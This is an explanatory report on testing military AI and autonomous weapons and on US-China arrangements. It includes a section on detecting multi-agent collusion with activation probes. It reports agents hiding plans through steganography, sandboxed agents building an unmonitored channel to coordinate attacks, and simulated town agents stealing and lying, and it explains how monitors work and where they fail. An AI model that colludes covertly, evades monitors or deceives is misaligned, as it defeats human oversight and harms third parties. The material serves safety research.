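All 25 agents ran on Mistral Small, which the researchers chose because GPT-4o and Claude suppressed the hostility or refused to take part. Both groups were therefore copies of one model with different personalities and beliefs, while opposing armies would probably use different models. That can matter a lot, since GPT-5.2 was far calmer against itself than against Claude in Payne's tournament. A direction computed in one model also can't be applied directly to another, because each network arranges its activations differently.

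The constant reminders also make this design differ from real conflict. An agent in the town could not make the other side feel safer by behaving well, because the next reminder would restore the feeling of threat. In a crisis between two AI advisers, one side's moves make the other feel threatened, and this design holds that part of the feedback loop constant.

In a wargame, researchers could record each model's threat score every turn, after it received the rival's move and before it chose its own. They could then measure how much a given move raised the score and how much a raised score changed the reply, which together make up the model's multiplier in the gain model. Separating the two would help because a model that exaggerates threats needs a different correction from one that reads them accurately but overreacts. Researchers could also steer the score down and check whether the exchange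 calmed.

### Reading several agents at once

A probe on one agent can miss things that exist only between agents, such as secret cooperation. Two agents can agree on a plan by hiding it in messages that look harmless, a technique known as steganography, and a monitor that reads every message may find nothing. Agents have already bypassed their monitors in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Confined to sandboxes, the agents used a flaw in a software installation tool to build an unmonitored channel and coordinate attacks on third parties.

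*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that has a probe on every agent and combines the scores. Combining them is hard because the number and identity of the colluding agents are unknown. Ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more (2¹⁰ − 10 − 1).

A monitor that watches the highest score in a group is better at catching a few colluders whose scores rise a lot, while one that watches the average is better at catching many whose scores each rise a little. Suppose a group has ten agents, and each innocent agent's score varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If two agents collude and their scores rise by 3, the highest score in the group rises by about 2, which is 3.5 times its normal variation, while the average rises by only 0.6, or 1.9 times its normal variation. If all ten collude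 and each score rises by 1, the average rises by 3.2 times its normal variation and the highest score by only 1.7 times.

One of the general solutions that Rose and colleagues use is the generalised likelihood ratio. For a set of scores *X*, it is

Λ = max *p*_G(*X*) / *p*₀(*X*)

Here *p*₀(*X*) is the probability of seeing these scores if nobody colludes, and *p*_G(*X*) is the probability of seeing them if group *G* colludes. Where these probabilities depend on unknown quantities, the monitor uses the best-fitting values. The maximum runs over all possible groups, so the ratio compares how well collusion by the most suspicious group explains the scores with how well no collusion explains them. When there is only one possible group and both probabilities are known, statisticians can prove that no test beats this ratio. When the group is unknown, no test is known to be best in every case, and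 no method won on every task in the experiments.

Rose and colleagues also address the false alarms that build up when a monitor runs for a long time. If a monitor checks for collusion on every turn and has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 turns. Their monitor instead keeps a running product. On each turn it multiplies the product by how much likelier the new scores are under collusion than without it, and it raises the alarm when the product passes 20. An inequality from probability theory guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring goes on. Evidence that favours collusion by 1.5 to 1 on every turn would trigger the alarm on the eighth. The guarantee holds strictly only if the monitor knows how the scores behave when nobody colludes and does not pick the most suspicious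 group afresh each turn.

### A near-perfect score and a weaker one

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on agents deliberating in committees, with some agents instructed to collude. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on different kinds of tasks. In one, agents playing blackjack colluded by counting cards and passing the information through public signals with a hidden meaning.

On this task the best method for each of four models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with collusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Language models that read only the transcripts could not tell cases with collusion from cases without it unless they had seen examples of the signalling. Claude Sonnet, given examples from the committee data that the probes had trained on, caught 11 of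 the 20 colluding runs.

These figures are for whichever method turned out best for each model, but the designers of a working monitor would have to choose a method beforehand. Even a near-perfect ranking can produce many false alarms when collusion is rare. If one case in a thousand involves collusion, and a monitor catches 95% of collusion and wrongly flags 3% of innocent cases, only about one alarm in 33 will be real. Rose and colleagues also mention later work by Das and colleagues, in which the colluding agents knew about the monitoring. The probes still ranked the cases well, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold could miss many more cases of collusion.

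Rose and colleagues also ran a harder test, applying the probes to environments built by others in which agents had started to collude without being instructed to. In one of these, reading the transcripts would have revealed the coordination in only 2 of 229 episodes with collusion. The probes transferred only partly to these environments. The researchers conclude that probes trained on instructed collusion may not fully capture the kind that emerges unprompted.

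The gap may exist because the activations of an agent told to collude in secret probably reflect that instruction as well as the collusion. An agent that drifts into cooperation has no such instruction. Training probes on unprompted collusion is the obvious fix, but researchers would first need to find enough examples, and transcripts don't show those cases.

A military could most directly use probes on its own systems. If one AI system plans strikes and another checks the plans, probes on both might show that the checker has started to go along with the planner. Probes could in principle also detect two opposing systems settling into a pattern that suits neither government, but someone would need access to the internal states of both.

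### Whose activations can anyone read?

All these methods need access to a model's internals. The town and collusion experiments used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A ministry that rents a closed commercial model gets back text rather than internal states, so it would depend on the supplier to run the probes. Wang and colleagues note that developers can monitor a model's actions or activations, and that OpenAI has so far also relied on its models' written reasoning.

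One side in a war can't inspect the activations or written reasoning of the other side's models, because both stay on the enemy's computers. Rose and colleagues' design assumes a single monitor with a probe on every agent, and no one in a war has that access.

A state can still learn something about its half of the exchange by giving its own adviser past enemy movements, some routine exercises and some real preparations for an attack, and comparing the threat scores. If a routine troop rotation scores as high as a mobilisation, the adviser is likely to recommend too strong a response, much like the sensors that overcounted the enemy's shots in the earlier example. Engineers could find and correct this fault without knowing anything about the other side's software.

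They could not find out how the enemy's adviser would score their own troop rotations. If intelligence suggested that the enemy had built its adviser on a particular open-weight model, they could download and probe that model. But their copy would lack the enemy's instructions, documents and further training, so it might score a rotation differently.

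## How are these systems tested, and what do the tests miss?

Armies decide whether an autonomous weapon is ready mainly by testing it, and the tests have to simulate enemies who will adapt once they encounter it. In the United States, the main rule is the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. The latest published version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" of three things. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or seek human input. It must be robust enough to make failures rare and limit the harm they do.

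An interceptor tested only against drones flying in a straight line would not meet this standard. But the directive doesn't define "sufficient confidence" numerically or list the countermeasures to test, so officials have to decide both for each weapon.

Senior officials also have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, notes that officials can waive this review for "urgent military need" and that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson, no weapon had needed the review as of 2019. The directive doesn't require the review for supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, though they still need testing. These systems are among the weapons most likely to fight other machines.

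### Did the directive change in 2026?

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its January 2023 rule. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave it 90 days to do this and requires a review every year after that. At the end of September the Pentagon had still not published a new version, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Washington Post.

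The hints about the direction of the update conflict. Adevărul reports that in September, at UN talks in Geneva, the United States and Russia got negotiators to drop several provisions from a draft international text, including one that would have required autonomous weapons to function predictably and safely. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who led the previous update, is less worried about this one and trusts the military to want reliable weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

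Congress may limit the Pentagon's control over these reviews. In June, a Senate committee approved a draft law that would write the directive's review process into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft repeats the standard about adaptive adversaries. It would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets and set up a database of failures and near misses.

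### Real drones and simulated enemies

The Department of Defense published two guidebooks for its testers in 2025. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in the input can change the output, the networks are opaque, and developers alter them so often that testers struggle to generalise from any one result. The guidebook leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

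The Department of Defense's September guidebook, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers military systems that act physically in the world but excludes decision aids that do not, such as a language model that advises a commander. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande see a similar gap in the directive. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, they argue that people still read it as a rule about drones and munitions, even though the software that assigns targets to those weapons can make the lethal decision.

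One of the main methods in the September guidebook is to mix live, virtual and constructive testing. Real people operate real equipment in a live test and simulated equipment in a virtual test. In a constructive test, both the people and the equipment are simulated. A mixed trial might fly one real interceptor while feeding its software the radar signals of 50 simulated drones. This tests the interceptor with a real engine in real wind, against a raid that would be too expensive to stage.

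The simulated part is only as good as the evidence behind it, and live flights provide less evidence than one might expect. Suppose a simulator predicts a 95% hit rate and the interceptor then hits 19 targets in 20 real flights. The result matches the prediction exactly, but an interceptor with a true hit rate of 80% would still hit at least 19 out of 20 about 7% of the time.

In adversarial testing, the testers play the enemy. They jam the radio link, fly decoys and approach from awkward directions. Software can search the simulator for places where behaviour changes abruptly. For example, it might vary the height of the sun and the target's speed until the interceptor goes from hitting to missing, and testers can then spend their few live flights near that boundary. In the most demanding version, testers train an attacker against the frozen system to estimate its exploitability, as researchers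 did with the Go program KataGo. If the attacker finds no weakness, it may not have been good enough.

### A simple controller that takes over

In runtime assurance, engineers add a monitor and a simple backup controller that they trust, rather than trying to predict everything a complicated controller might do. On a drone, for example, a neural network flies until the monitor calculates that the drone is about to cross a limit, and the backup then takes over.

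Suppose a drone must stay inside a zone and is flying towards the edge at 50 metres per second. If the backup can brake at 10 m/s², the drone needs 125 metres to stop (50² / (2 × 10)), plus the 5 metres it travels if braking starts a tenth of a second late. So the monitor has to switch to the backup at least 130 metres from the edge. American F-16s carry a system that works on the same principle. When it calculates that the jet is about to hit the ground, it takes control from the pilot and pulls up.

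Engineers then need to prove only that the monitor and the backup work, and both can be short pieces of ordinary code. The neural network will stay in the zone however strangely it behaves.

This is also one of the few methods that can limit escalation without predicting what the other side will do. Any upper limit on price would have stopped the two Amazon sellers. Similarly, a monitor could hold a battery to a fixed number of shots per minute until a person approves more, whatever the enemy's multiplier is. The drawback is that an enemy who sends more targets than the limit allows will get some of them through.

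Opponents can also attack the safeguard. If jamming shifts the drone's estimate of its own position by 200 metres, the monitor will switch to the backup too late. An enemy who works out where the drone's permitted area ends can escape across the boundary, or fly close to it to make the backup take over when it suits them. Engineers can only enforce limits defined by things the sensors can measure, such as distance, speed and ammunition. A rule against attacking civilians is only as reliable as the software that recognises civilians.

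### Recording decisions and arguing from evidence

When an interceptor misses, its flight path rarely shows why. The September guidebook therefore includes cognitive instrumentation, which means recording a system's internal decision data during a test, such as what it detected, how it classified the object and which action it chose. Suppose an interceptor misses 5 targets in 100 flights. The records might show that the camera never found the target in three cases, and that in the other two it did but the software steered the wrong way. The score alone would not show that a better camera would fix only three of the misses.

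Recording intermediate decisions works best in systems built from separate parts, like Lockheed Martin's simulated fighter pilot, which has a selector and three controllers. If a single network turns the camera image directly into throttle and rudder settings, there are only activations to record, and testers have to train probes to interpret them. In a fight between machines, testers would also have records from only one machine.

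An assurance case organises all this evidence into a structured argument. Its top claim might be that the interceptor will not attack a crewed aircraft. The narrower claims supporting it might be that the software recognises crewed aircraft, that it breaks off an attack when the identification is uncertain, and that the backup keeps the interceptor below a certain height. Each is listed with the tests that support it, so reviewers can see which claims lack evidence and how doubts add up. If they are 95% sure of each of three independent claims, and the argument needs all three, they should be only about 86% sure of the conclusion.

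For weapons that face adaptive opponents, the most useful part of an assurance case is probably its list of assumptions. If the case assumes that enemy drones fly slower than 300 km/h, readers can see which claims no longer hold once a faster one appears. But an assurance case can't help with an assumption that nobody thought to write down, such as that the enemy's drone will not react.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

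Some failures are serious enough that even a very low rate matters. Suppose an interceptor has a probability *p* of attacking a friendly aircraft in any one encounter. The chance of seeing no such failure in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*np*)

If a system fails independently in each trial with a small probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is about exp(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With 300 clean trials, they can say it is below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one of them fails.

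A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable standard. In one week of November 2026, Ukraine faced more than 1,900 drones. If each had led to one encounter, a system with that failure rate would have failed about once every five weeks at that pace. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, estimated that American Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could lead to tragedies like the loss of the British Tornado.

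The 30,000 trials cover one opponent in one set of conditions. Five types of opponent, four kinds of weather and three versions of the software make 60 combinations, and testing each to the same standard would take 1.8 million encounters. At ten live flights a day, even the original 30,000 would take more than eight years.

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. If an encounter lasts five seconds and the simulator runs in real time, a hundred computers can run 1.8 million encounters in about a day. But the simulator's accuracy then limits what the results can show. If it gets something important wrong in 1 encounter out of 1,000, no number of runs will support a claim about events that happen in 1 out of 10,000. The trials must also be independent. Running 300 scenarios 100 times each produces 30,000 results, but if each scenario comes out much the same every time, they provide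 little more evidence than 300 results would.

The number of combinations grows even faster when many systems share a battlefield. With 20 types of system, there are 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), which would need 5.7 million encounters to test, and 1,140 groups of three.

Testers do not fly every combination of conditions. Ten conditions with three settings each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen flights can include every possible pair of settings. Such a plan is good at catching a failure that happens nearly every time rain and a low sun coincide, but it is very unlikely to catch one that happens once in 10,000 flights.

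A more basic problem with applying the 3/*n* rule to war is that it assumes future encounters will resemble those in the test. An enemy who finds a rare weakness, such as the interceptor's tendency to miss drones with a low sun behind them, will aim for it every time. More random trials would make the estimate of the average failure rate more precise but no more relevant. Counting trials without failures therefore can't show that a system meets the directive's requirement on adaptive adversaries.

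### When each drone passes and the pair fails

CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a study by Josh Wallin, is about failures that appear only when several autonomous systems operate together. It opens with a fictional scene set in 2035, in which a commander sends two loitering munitions, drones that can wait in the air before diving at a target, to attack what seems to be a tank. The munitions come from different manufacturers. One identifies the vehicle as an enemy tank, and the other identifies it with equal confidence as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents them from contacting a person, and their batteries are running low.

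Testing each drone alone would not settle what the pair should do when they disagree. Suppose each identifies 95% of vehicles correctly and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 9.5% of vehicles. If they attack only when both identify a vehicle as an enemy, they will attack 0.25% of friendly vehicles but spare almost 10% of enemy ones. If they attack when either does, these two figures swap. The second rule makes the risk to friendly vehicles 39 times higher, even though each drone is as accurate as before. The rule applies only to the pair, and it may be that neither manufacturer wrote or tested it.

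Wallin argues that existing technical standards mostly cover how machines communicate, and that autonomous systems also need standards for how they behave. Human pilots learn shared procedures for staying out of each other's way, and drones would need similar ones. Wallin also recommends that programmes share simulation tools and that testing authorities certify how well systems work together.

These remedies suit systems on the same side, whose owners can agree on a standard and test both machines together, which an enemy will not do. The study is still useful evidence for conflict between opponents, because if two American drones can each pass their tests and then fail together, good results for each of two opposing systems are even weaker evidence of how they will interact. But the scene is invented to illustrate the danger and doesn't show how often such failures occur.

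### A tournament between machines

The most direct way to find out what two autonomous systems do to each other is to run them against each other. DARPA did this at its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, where seven programs attacked and repaired software. The programs ran on a simplified operating system DARPA had built for the contest, so they could not harm real computers.

The scoring made repairing software a strategic decision. In each round, a team's score for each piece of software was its availability, from 0 to 100, doubled if no rival had broken into it, and multiplied again for successful attacks on others. Without such attacks, a fully available program earned 200 points a round, or 100 if a rival had broken into it. Installing a repair took the software offline for one round, so it earned nothing in that round.

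Suppose a program finds a flaw in its own software with *k* rounds left, and the chance that a rival is exploiting that flaw is *q*. The program earns (200 − 100*q*)*k* points on average if it leaves the flaw alone, and 200(*k* − 1) if it makes a repair that works perfectly. The repair is worth making only if *qk* is above 2, so with 20 rounds left, *q* must be above 10%. The best decision therefore depended on what the opponents had discovered, which a test of how well a program repairs flaws would have missed.

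Repairs also gave rivals information, because the programs could obtain, study and copy the repaired software that other teams had installed. The team behind Mechanical Phish, which came third, anticipated this and hid a back door in its repairs, so that anyone who copied one would become vulnerable. Mayhem developed a fault partway through but still won because its early lead was large enough. It then entered a contest against human teams and finished last.

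One tournament can't show much about how often a behaviour occurs. The seven programs formed only 21 pairs and met once, under one scoring rule, and a different penalty for repairs might have changed the ranking. But the tournament did expose behaviour that depends on opponents, at modest cost and in a place where failures did no damage.

In some later contests, the systems have not attacked each other. One was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025 and tested programs built around language models on much more realistic software. The finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, and they also discovered 18 real flaws. The results show how well such programs find and repair flaws, but not what happens when a rival responds. The AlphaDogfight Trials did put AI pilots against each other, but only in simulation.

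### Who does the testing?

The Pentagon had difficulty testing AI even before its recent cuts. In 2023 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported that the Air Force had not yet developed a standard, repeatable way to test AI-enabled systems. They recommended testing throughout a system's life, because the software and its surroundings keep changing. Both 2025 guidebooks also recommend this, so the methods have advanced since 2023, at least in written guidance.

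Fewer people are now available to judge weapons tests independently. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the service buying a weapon would judge its tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46, calling some of its functions redundant and expecting to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate draft would make the same office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries.

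The effect of the cuts so far is hard to judge. The office exists to find faults that others have missed, so with fewer staff it would probably report fewer faults whether or not weapons were improving.

A separate Pentagon group, which oversees the responsible use of AI, is also understaffed. Congressional auditors found that it had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The auditors also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is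 how a military would notice that an opponent had changed its tactics since the last test.

The White House memorandum does ask for more testing in some respects. It calls for standardised methods for evaluating AI in national security and, if Congress provides the money, a dedicated test range.

### The case for fielding sooner

The Pentagon under Hegseth wants to learn more about these systems by using them. In September 2026 he started Project Agincourt, which is intended to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare. The project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to buy in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. A September memo on counter-drone weapons, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, tells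 commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. It also allows interim approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk, and stops the services from repeating a safety review unless there has been a material change.

There is a good argument for using systems in combat before testing is finished. An interceptor that stops 60% of drones today may be worth more than one that will stop 80% after another year of testing. If 100 drones arrive each week, the weaker interceptor would stop about 3,100 during that year. Combat also provides an enemy who is trying to win, which test ranges lack. Bondar and Mande write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia learns from every engagement. They propose that the United States start experimenting in its own training exercises, which would avoid some of the danger of learning in combat.

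The argument works best for failures that are frequent, visible and survivable. A crew knows within seconds that its interceptor has missed, and after a hundred misses engineers have plenty of data. They will learn much less about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 encounters, or about a drone that attacked the wrong vehicle out of sight behind enemy lines. Reusing test results saves time when neither the system nor the threat has changed. But the enemy can change while the weapon stays the same, and officials may not consider that a material change to the system they approved.

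Independent testing matters more as the pace increases, and the new arrangements may weaken it. One of the new bodies, Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare, would handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Combining these jobs should help operators report problems quickly to the people who can fix them, but it also puts the people who judge whether a weapon is ready under pressure to deploy it.

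## How can a system be tested against opponents its makers do not have?

Even a fully staffed, independent testing office would not have the enemy's system to test against. The Pentagon's directive calls for tests against adaptive adversaries, but testers usually have to invent the adversary.

The choice of opponent matters because language models seem to behave differently depending on whom they face. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 was calmer against a copy of itself than against Claude. Emergence AI, an American company that builds AI agents for businesses, has tried to measure this effect over a longer period.

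### The same models in different company

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten language-model agents, that ran for 15 days. In four towns, all ten agents ran on one model. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini. All five towns had the same roles, starting resources and rules. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents had tools for punching, stealing and setting fires. Agents had to keep earning energy and died if they ran out.

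The table gives the share of each model's actions that broke a rule by punching, stealing or arson.

| Model | Town with only this model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Emergence AI's publicity focused on the last row. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict, a business technology site, that agents that behaved predictably on their own became less predictable among agents built on other models. The company's web report, *Emergence World*, suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe habits from its neighbours.

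The evidence for that is thin. The two Claude agents broke the rules three times in 8,168 actions, and one of them, Kade, was responsible for all three. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the Claude-only town had no violations, because ten agents as active as these two would have committed about 15 at the same rate. But three violations by one agent in one run could also come from a single quarrel.

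Grok provides better evidence that company matters, and its behaviour improved. Its violation rate in the mixed town was about a tenth of what it was among its own kind, where all ten agents were dead within four days. Perhaps an agent with fewer violent neighbours has less to retaliate against. (The Grok-only rate also comes entirely from those four days, so the two figures cover different stretches of time.)

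Claude's honesty also seems to have improved in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues checked what agents said against the town's ledger. In the Claude-only town, they confirmed 18 cases in which an agent pleaded for credits it didn't need. They confirmed 12 deceptions in the mixed town, none of them by its two Claude agents. If those two had lied as often as the agents in the Claude-only town, they would have told three or four lies.

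Anyone who had predicted the mixed town from the single-model towns would therefore have been wrong in both directions, and this is the best-supported part of Nitta's claim. The exact numbers are less reliable. Emergence ran each town several times and reports that the broad outcome was consistent, but it gives figures for only one run of each, and it used cheaper models rather than the companies' best. Its web report lists 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, probably because the two totals cover different things. Emergence says it is not making causal claims about the models. The agents were also neighbours rather than enemies, and none had orders to defeat the others.

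Akkil and colleagues conclude that certifiers should test models in mixtures like those the models will meet in use. A bank might know roughly which other agents its own agents will deal with, but an army doesn't, because its enemy keeps that secret.

### Building a stand-in

A surrogate opponent is a stand-in for an enemy system that testers cannot obtain. The best surrogates probably start from captured equipment. Ukrainian investigators could read the code on the Molniya drone from Zaporizhzhia, and engineers with a module like that could in principle run its software in a simulator against their own interceptor. But they would have only the version on that drone, and the next batch may carry a different one. They would also have much less to work with if the enemy encrypted its modules.

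Without a copy of the enemy's system, engineers have to infer its policy from radar tracks and video, which show only how it responded to tactics already used against it. If every interceptor so far has approached from behind, the records contain nothing about how the enemy drone reacts to a head-on approach, which may be the tactic the engineers want to test. A surrogate built from those records will still react to a head-on approach in the simulator, but its reaction will be a guess.

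Choosing tactics by their scores against a surrogate adds another error. Suppose engineers compare 20 tactics, each of which would really succeed half the time, and the surrogate's flaws randomly raise or lower each score by about 10 percentage points. The highest-scoring tactic will then appear to succeed about 69% of the time because the flaws happened to favor it, but in combat it will still succeed only half the time.

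Engineers can rely less on one guess about the opponent by simulating many different opponents. A simulator might include drones that dodge when the interceptor is 800 metres away, drones that wait until 200 metres, and drones that never dodge. Testers should report results for each opponent separately, because a high average can hide a drone that always escapes.

The population of opponents contains only those that somebody thought of or a training program found. After nine rounds of training against improving attackers, KataGo, when it didn't search deeply, still lost to a separately trained attacker. Engineers can keep some opponents out of training and use them only in the final test, to see how the system handles unfamiliar opponents. But if the same people designed both groups, an enemy may be less like the training opponents than the test opponents are.

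Preparing for every opponent also lowers performance against the most likely one. The interceptor in the earlier example hits 90% of the time if it commits to the side the drone breaks towards and 30% if it picks the wrong side. If four-fifths of the simulated drones break left, an interceptor that always commits left will hit 78% of them, while one that picks a side at random will hit 60%. If the enemy switches to always breaking right, the first interceptor's hit rate drops to 30%, while the second's stays at 60%. Which one is better depends on how much the engineers trust their information about the enemy.

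### Learning from real encounters

Combat is the only test against the real opponent, but its data are poor. An interceptor that crashes may take its records with it.

It can also take a while to notice that the enemy has changed something. A crew that launches ten interceptors a week and normally hits 80% of its targets will hit six or fewer in about one week in eight through bad luck alone. If ten crews pool their results and the weekly total falls from 80 hits out of 100 to 60, luck is no longer a plausible explanation. Sharing data between units therefore matters about as much as collecting it.

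Peacetime encounters can mislead as well. Militaries keep some radar and jamming settings in reserve for war so that rivals can't study them beforehand, and they could do the same with software. There may be no useful data on the most dangerous pairs of opponents. The United States and China have never fought each other with autonomous systems, and the purpose of studying a flash war between them is to prevent one.

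### A neutral place to test

The owners of both systems could also cooperate on testing. In a SIPRI essay on AI agents, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva propose secure, neutral sandboxes in which models from different companies can interact. Laboratories mostly evaluate their models in-house, and no framework requires or enables them to test how their agents behave with a competitor's. They suggest that the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency), the network of government AI safety institutes or the industry's Frontier Model Forum could help coordinate such tests.

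Boulanin and colleagues worry about accidents between commercial agents as well as war, and one of their examples is a contest between states. An agent built to break into networks might learn that more aggressive attacks work better, while the agent defending a network learns that striking back works better than blocking. Both would be doing their jobs well, but together they could draw their governments into a spiral of cyberattacks. Testing each agent against a passive opponent would probably not reveal this, because the opponent would not escalate in return.

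A shared sandbox looks feasible for companies, since customers will connect the companies' agents to each other anyway. Armies could benefit indirectly, because testing a public model might expose a tendency that a military version of it inherits.

To test their actual military systems against each other in a sandbox, two governments would need a host they both trust. Each would give the host a sealed copy of its system. The host would run thousands of simulated crises between the two systems and release only the results the governments had agreed to share, such as whether the violence passed a certain level.

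Rivals have good reasons to refuse a shared test. The attackers that beat KataGo needed a frozen copy to practise on, and a shared test could give each side something close to a frozen copy of the other's system. Releasing only a yes or no after each test would leak far less, but with 20 well-chosen tests a government could still, in principle, single out one of about a million (2²⁰) possible settings in the other side's software. The host would therefore have to limit the number of tests and control who designs them. Either government could also submit a less aggressive version than the one it fields, and the results would then not be for the systems that would meet in a conflict.

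Some exchanges avoid these problems because they leave the fielded system out. Governments can compare testing methods, showing a rival how to look for faults without revealing which ones they found. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described roughly this on 10 November 2026, when he said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side can also run its own advisers against the other country's open-weight models without anyone's permission. And governments can announce how their machines will behave without revealing how the software works.

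### An incidents agreement for machines

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made an agreement that covered behaviour alone. In the 1960s, their warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other at sea, and ships sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other, signal what they were about to do, and refrain from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The two navies also met every year to review what had gone wrong. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft.

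Such rules cover only what the other side can see, so neither side has to disclose its code, and violations would often show up on radar. They could also stop some feedback loops from starting. In the gain model, a rule against firing first sets the opening number of shots to zero, and the number then stays at zero whatever the multipliers are. But a false detection could make one machine register an attack that had not happened, so the agreement would also need a limit on replies.

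The rules would also make testing easier. If both sides' drones stay at least 500 metres apart in peacetime, testers can concentrate on cases near that limit, such as a gust of wind or a position error bringing two drones too close together.

Machines may follow such rules too literally, however. An opponent that knows a drone will always give way at 500 metres can herd it anywhere, while a human captain would notice and stop giving way. It's also hard to tell from outside whether a person or a program is steering a craft, so the rules would work best if they applied to both. In wartime, neither side would have much reason to follow them.

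The United States and China already have rules of behaviour for encounters in the air and at sea. Their militaries met in Shanghai in November 2026 to review how these had worked over the year, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-linked newspaper Global Times. Extending the rules to autonomous craft would be simpler than negotiating a new agreement, because the two militaries already review them every year.

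### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses the ordinary term. As Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

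One use of a channel between rivals is to report an accident. In Payne's nuclear tournament, no model ever told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, and the rivals usually assumed the worst. But the other side also has to believe the report. Suppose 30% of unexpected attacks by a country's machines are accidents, and the country reports all of them. If it also passes off half of its deliberate attacks as accidents, only 46% of its reports will be true. If it has to supply the machine's records and can fake them convincingly for only one in ten deliberate attacks, 81% of its reports will be true. However, records detailed enough to convince a rival might also reveal how the system works.

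The channel can't help during a fast exchange, because people need minutes to make a call and understand the answer. It could help between engagements, when leaders are deciding whether to retaliate.

A separate agreement would cover military crises in general. In September the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that says the Chinese statement gave few details. By mid-November the talks were moving slowly because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much the memorandum should cover, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting. Experts cited there say the existing arrangements suit accidental collisions but not a major crisis, such as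 one over Taiwan.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In China's vaguer account, quoted in the same article, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, without singling out military decisions.

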